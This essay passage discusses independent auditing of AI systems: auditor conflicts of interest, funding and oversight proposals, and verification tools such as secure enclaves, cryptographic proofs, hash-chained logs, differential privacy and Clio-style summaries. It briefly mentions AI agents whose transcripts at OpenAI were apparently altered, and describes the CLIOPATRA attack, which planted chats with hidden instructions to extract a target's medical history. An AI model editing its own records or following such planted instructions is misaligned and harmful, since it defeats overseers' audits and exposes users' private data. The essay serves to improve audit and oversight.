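Working inside a company could strengthen such ties. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But in the same article Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people. Both points are right, since the conversations that help an auditor find missing records also make it harder to criticise the people who supplied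 them.

Donors can have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces financial and staffing links between the AI industry and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good and is especially concerned about AI risk. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some assessors have come under attack for their closeness to the movement.

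Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, does not cover recent jobs at the company, pending job offers or donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An assessor could therefore meet the standard and still have reasons to be lenient, though this does not show that any particular report was wrong.

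### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough if the auditor hopes for more work. They list insurers, business customers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as other possible sources of funding. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so their proposals would bring their employers business.

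A levy on all lenders could pay for audits of their screeners. This would remove the direct financial tie that existed in Gujarat, as long as lenders couldn't choose the auditor. It would have done little for the Meta studies, because the academics already took no money.

Insurers have a strong incentive to estimate accurately what they may have to pay. But an applicant who is unfairly refused and never sues costs the insurer nothing, so an auditor working for the insurer would have little reason to look for such cases.

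Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they evaluate. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund assessors through grants and competitions. That would reduce their need for company money, though a government could cut the budget of an assessor whose findings embarrassed it.

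**Assignment by a regulator.** If the supervisor drew an auditor at random from an approved list, the lender couldn't choose a lenient one, and the supervisor couldn't pick a firm likely to defend its earlier approval. Auditors assigned to developers would also need a legal right of access. METR would then have less reason to worry about future invitations. An assigned team at Meta with that right could have decided the order of its work and demanded the network data, but it would still have needed to know that the data existed.

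Assigning an auditor also doesn't settle what the auditor must examine. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York's hiring law, which it considers too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If a law requires the auditor to check only whether a lender has a written fairness policy, an honest auditor can report that it does without examining the lender's decisions.

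### Rules for auditors

Bans on other paid work address a different conflict of interest. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law has restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule would stop a firm from designing the lender's fairness tests and then auditing them. It wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, which came from the audit contract itself.

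Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%. Such a limit is hard to meet with so few leading AI companies, because even an auditor paid equally by six clients would get almost 17% of its income from each.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. They would help most with embedded assessors, who spend months beside possible future employers. The drawback is that they exclude recent employees, who often understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting these employees work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit.

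Rotating auditors looks less promising on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a client, but false reports were still common, presumably because the next auditor also wanted a reputation for leniency.

All these rules need someone to enforce them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The power to withdraw accreditation is not enough by itself. Gujarat's regulator had that power, but without repeat readings it had little evidence of which auditors were lying. An AI oversight body should therefore repeat some audits itself, with the same access as the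 original auditor.

### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers who work without a company's help or permission can still run a serious experiment on its feed, and they don't have to worry about the company withdrawing its support. In 2024, a US team used a browser extension to change what 1,256 volunteers saw on X for ten days. According to Science Media Centre Spain, the team found that more exposure to hostile political posts increased polarisation and less exposure reduced it, in contrast to the Meta-funded studies. The experiments differed in platform, length and what they changed, so the contrast doesn't prove that Meta's involvement affected the results of the studies it funded.

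These researchers take legal risks, however. A company's terms of service may forbid such tests, and the company can suspend their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers from suspension and lawsuits only if they test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this in their own terms now, without waiting for a law.

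A safe harbour for lending could protect a university team that submits fictitious applications to the lender, if the team registers the plan with the supervisor first and uses no real person's identity. The team could find out whether a surname changes the result, but it couldn't read the logs or traces.

Bagchi and colleagues, who criticised the Meta studies, worked independently but relied on data that Meta provided under a sharing agreement. They noted in 2024 that Meta hadn't updated the dataset since 2022. A safe harbour would protect researchers like them from lawsuits, but it wouldn't oblige Meta to supply newer data.

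## Ways to share findings without sharing raw records

Several techniques let an outsider learn a particular fact from a company's records without taking a copy of them. This weakens the usual reason companies give for refusing to share data, which is that the records would reveal other information too.

| Technique | What goes in | Who computes | What comes out | What the outsider takes on trust | Use on real AI systems |
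|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Raw records | The reader | Checked notes | That the company supplied the right records | Transcripts at OpenAI |
| Secure hardware | A secret model and a secret test | A sealed chip | Test results | The chip makers and the cloud company | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Cryptographic proof | A model and a prompt | The developer | An answer with a proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Open-weight models |
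| Hash chain | Log entries | The logging software | Short fingerprints | Whoever first wrote the entries | A related method on Llama 2 |
| Differential privacy | Records and a counting question | Whoever holds the records | A slightly wrong count | That the holder counted honestly | Meta's estimates of race, which include random noise |
| Bulk summaries | Conversations and a question | An AI model | Categories and percentages | The company and the model's judgement | Conversations with Claude |

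### Supervised reading

In a reading room, an auditor reads raw records on the company's computers, can't copy them, and leaves with notes that the company has checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR's visits to OpenAI worked much like this. The Digital Services Act's secure environments for researchers are a remote version.

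This protects the company better than it protects Keller, whose name the reader still sees. Reading is also slow, which is why METR's team left most of it to AI agents. But a reader can notice something nobody thought to ask about. For example, an auditor who opens the refused application to check the rent might see the flatmate's transfers.

### A secret test and a secret model

Some audits involve two secrets. The developer wants to protect its model, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the developer can't train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as a problem for both sides, and secure hardware is one answer to it. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, even from the computer's owner. A test in one runs roughly like this:

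1. One side starts the enclave, usually in a cloud company's data centre.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Both sides compare this with the software they agreed on. Their request includes a fresh random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.
3. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
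4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts if software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of this method to test one organisation's secret commercial model on another's secret questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, used held-back questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with questions about harmful content in Singapore. The paper gives no scores, so it provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

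The encryption reduces computing speed by less than 5%, according to NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chip. People cause much longer delays. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used an old public model and five rows of test data. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation, even though they were all on the same call. Legal agreements and code review were still the main source of delay in 2026. The Gemini test used only one graphics chip, while the largest models need many.

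Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper is more cautious, because an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip makers don't collude, and here Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model. Google's own service also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. The test was still an improvement on a contract alone, since the questions were much less likely to slip into training data by accident. An enclave run by a company with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

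Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues in such a system, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded settings after fingerprinting its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code without changing the fingerprint.

A developer could also submit a specially prepared model for testing. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that addresses this by posting the audited model's fingerprint and the audit result to a public log. The model then answers customers from inside another enclave, which starts only if the fingerprint matches. The applicant could then verify that the model behind the refusal was the one the auditor had tested. The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary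 processors at 1.84 tokens a second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A graphics chip without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The researchers expect enclaves on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, then attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone can then check that this model produces this answer from this prompt, without having the model. This would expose faked responses like those in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, because a lender that secretly swapped the surname on an auditor's test application couldn't produce a valid proof for the original application.

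Proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But at that rate, proofs for 1,000 loan applications of 4,096 tokens each would cost an auditor about $64 and take about 26 hours on one graphics chip.

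Sable is meant for open-weight models, because roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal all of a model's parameters. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement being proved is true. Anthropic has built a system, FlashProve, that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one chip, but by default each proof checks only one token of the answer.

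These systems prove facts about a modified version of the model. Normal models use approximate arithmetic whose results vary slightly between runs, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Sable's main test, that version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proof to apply to the system they use.

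*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the original model's computation and allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The proofs also don't cover whether the information returned by outside tools is true. If the lender's document server sent an incomplete bank statement, a valid proof would show only that the model had processed that statement correctly.

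Because full proofs take a lot of computation, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends using them for audits on demand, and using secure hardware or sampling for systems that handle a constant stream of cases.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

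$$h_4 = H(h_3,\ \text{entry}_4)$$

Suppose the lender sends the latest fingerprint to its supervisor every evening. In the spring, worried about those 98 seconds, it edits the log so that the officer seems to have taken ten minutes. The edited entry produces a different $h_4$, which changes every later fingerprint. When the supervisor recalculates the chain, it no longer matches the fingerprints it received. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code, relies on the same idea.

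The supervisor's copy is essential because a lender with the only copy could edit an entry and recalculate the whole chain. The lender should also add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out a short entry such as "officer 117 accepted" by hashing likely guesses. If the chain contains only fingerprints of the bank statements, the lender can delete the statements on schedule without breaking the chain.

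*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) hashed every intermediate value in one run of a Llama 2 model into a tree in 5.8 milliseconds, while proving the run with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The hashes give a weaker guarantee, since they show only that nobody changed the values afterwards. A verifier then checks a few of the values.

A hash chain might have helped METR with the altered transcripts at OpenAI. If separate software had hashed each message as it appeared and stored the hashes where the agents couldn't write, investigators could have detected every later edit. But hashing can't show that an entry was false when someone wrote it, or recover information that nobody recorded.

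### Counting with noise

A regulator may need only a statistic, but statistics can still reveal information about individuals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example with a group of 100 conversations. If 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, the remaining one must show high frustration, even if the company withheld that category because it was too small.

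Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise to each answer. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ by one application. A method $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set of possible answers $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so including any one application can make an answer at most 1.65 times as likely.

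Suppose the supervisor asks how many of 10,000 refused applications had a trace that mentioned the applicant's postcode, and the true count is 412. One application can change the count by at most 1, so the lender draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale $1/\varepsilon = 2$. The chance that the noise is larger than $t$ in either direction is

$$\Pr(|\text{noise}| > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

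For $t = 6$ this is 5%, so 95% of the time the supervisor gets an answer between about 406 and 418, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

If the supervisor asks about one branch with five such cases, the same noise gives an answer anywhere from about −1 to 11. The answer is off by at least half the true figure about 29% of the time, and it has a 4% chance of being zero or less. If the problem is at that branch, the supervisor has to read the five files.

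The noise also lets a dishonest lender report one case at the branch instead of five and blame chance, although it couldn't get away with reporting 300 instead of 412. Each answer uses up some privacy. After ten different questions at 0.5 each, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 5 and the factor is about 148, which protects hardly anyone. The lender and the supervisor need to agree in advance on a limit for the combined $\varepsilon$, or the lender could claim the limit had been reached when a question became awkward. The guarantee also covers only one application at a time, so if Keller appears in three files, the factor for Keller is about 4.5.

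### Summaries of conversations in bulk

A count works only if someone already knows what to look for. *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic uses to find patterns in millions of conversations. A researcher writes a question, and Claude answers it for each conversation. Software groups similar answers and drops groups below a minimum size. Claude then describes the remaining groups, and the researcher sees only the descriptions and the group sizes.

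In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, use the tool. Each team wrote its own questions and studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports an early finding by the Stanford team that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The teams could publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups it reviewed for each team, mainly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards.

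Anthropic found the work slow and costly. The partnerships began in February and the first results came out in August. Mistakes were also hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude data. Anthropic removed one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had confused Claude.

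Claude also answers questions when the conversation gives it no basis to. Asked about a user's attitude to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still. Its labels also tend to exaggerate problems. For example, "legal guidance" may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If the lender used such a tool to summarise 10,000 refusals, it might produce a group about flatmates' payments that nobody had asked for. The auditor should treat that group as a lead and check the real files.

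The privacy of these summaries is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions. Clio grouped the planted chats with the real one, and its summary revealed the target's illness. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and the histories they extracted were almost always correct. The medical chats were artificial, and the attack succeeded less often on larger datasets.

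Anthropic had hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's data, and they couldn't identify any user in two weeks. But they worked only from the published results, because Anthropic considered planted conversations too impractical to be a serious risk. Random sampling from Claude's enormous traffic makes planting conversations much harder, but the audit didn't test that attack. Annamalai and colleagues note that outside researchers would be better placed to try it because they know a study's design. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which would force an attacker to plant more chats. Annamalai and colleagues don't think such measures are enough without formal guarantees, which they say another chat-analysis system, Urania, provides.

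### What these methods can't check

Suppose the lender chains its log, proves each recommendation and adds noise to its answer to the postcode question. The supervisor would then know that about 412 traces mention the postcode and that nobody edited them later.

But traces can leave out what influenced a decision, so the screener may have used the postcode in other cases too. Some of the 412 may mention the postcode only to confirm an address. The count also depends on the search rule, because a search for the word "postcode" would miss a trace containing "lives in a high-default district". If the supervisor wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions, it would learn more from paired tests with different postcodes than from this count.

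Some events leave no record to hash or count, and cryptography can't recover them. For example, if a loan officer tells a customer not to bother applying, there is no refusal to record, so that customer is missing from the 10,000.

### Who chooses the computation

Supporters think these tools remove secrecy as an excuse for refusing audits. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* argues that one side previously always had to risk its secrets, either by handing over the model or by revealing the test. Developers now have a weaker case for refusing an audit on the grounds that their model might leak.

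The opposing worry is that companies will use the tools to control what others can find out. In the Gemini test, code ran only if both sides approved it, so Google could have vetoed any question. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method that can in principle prove the result of any computation, but notes that a company may decline to take part if the audit would reveal its training data. Anthropic's pilot allowed more freedom, since the teams chose their questions. But Anthropic chose the teams, all of which it already knew, and had the final say on what data to share. It also excluded business customers, so a lender's refusals could not have appeared.

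I think the critics are right about voluntary arrangements. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that will inform voluntary standards, but voluntary standards would leave the company's veto in place. The tools would be more useful to someone with legal power. If a supervisor orders the lender to run a particular count, the lender can no longer refuse on the grounds that the files are confidential. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and a law could give them that right. A company that objected to a method should have to offer another, as under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but I would also require the alternative to answer the same question just as well and as quickly. Without the requirement for speed, a lender could propose a six-month enclave project when an auditor could settle the matter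 by reading files for a week.
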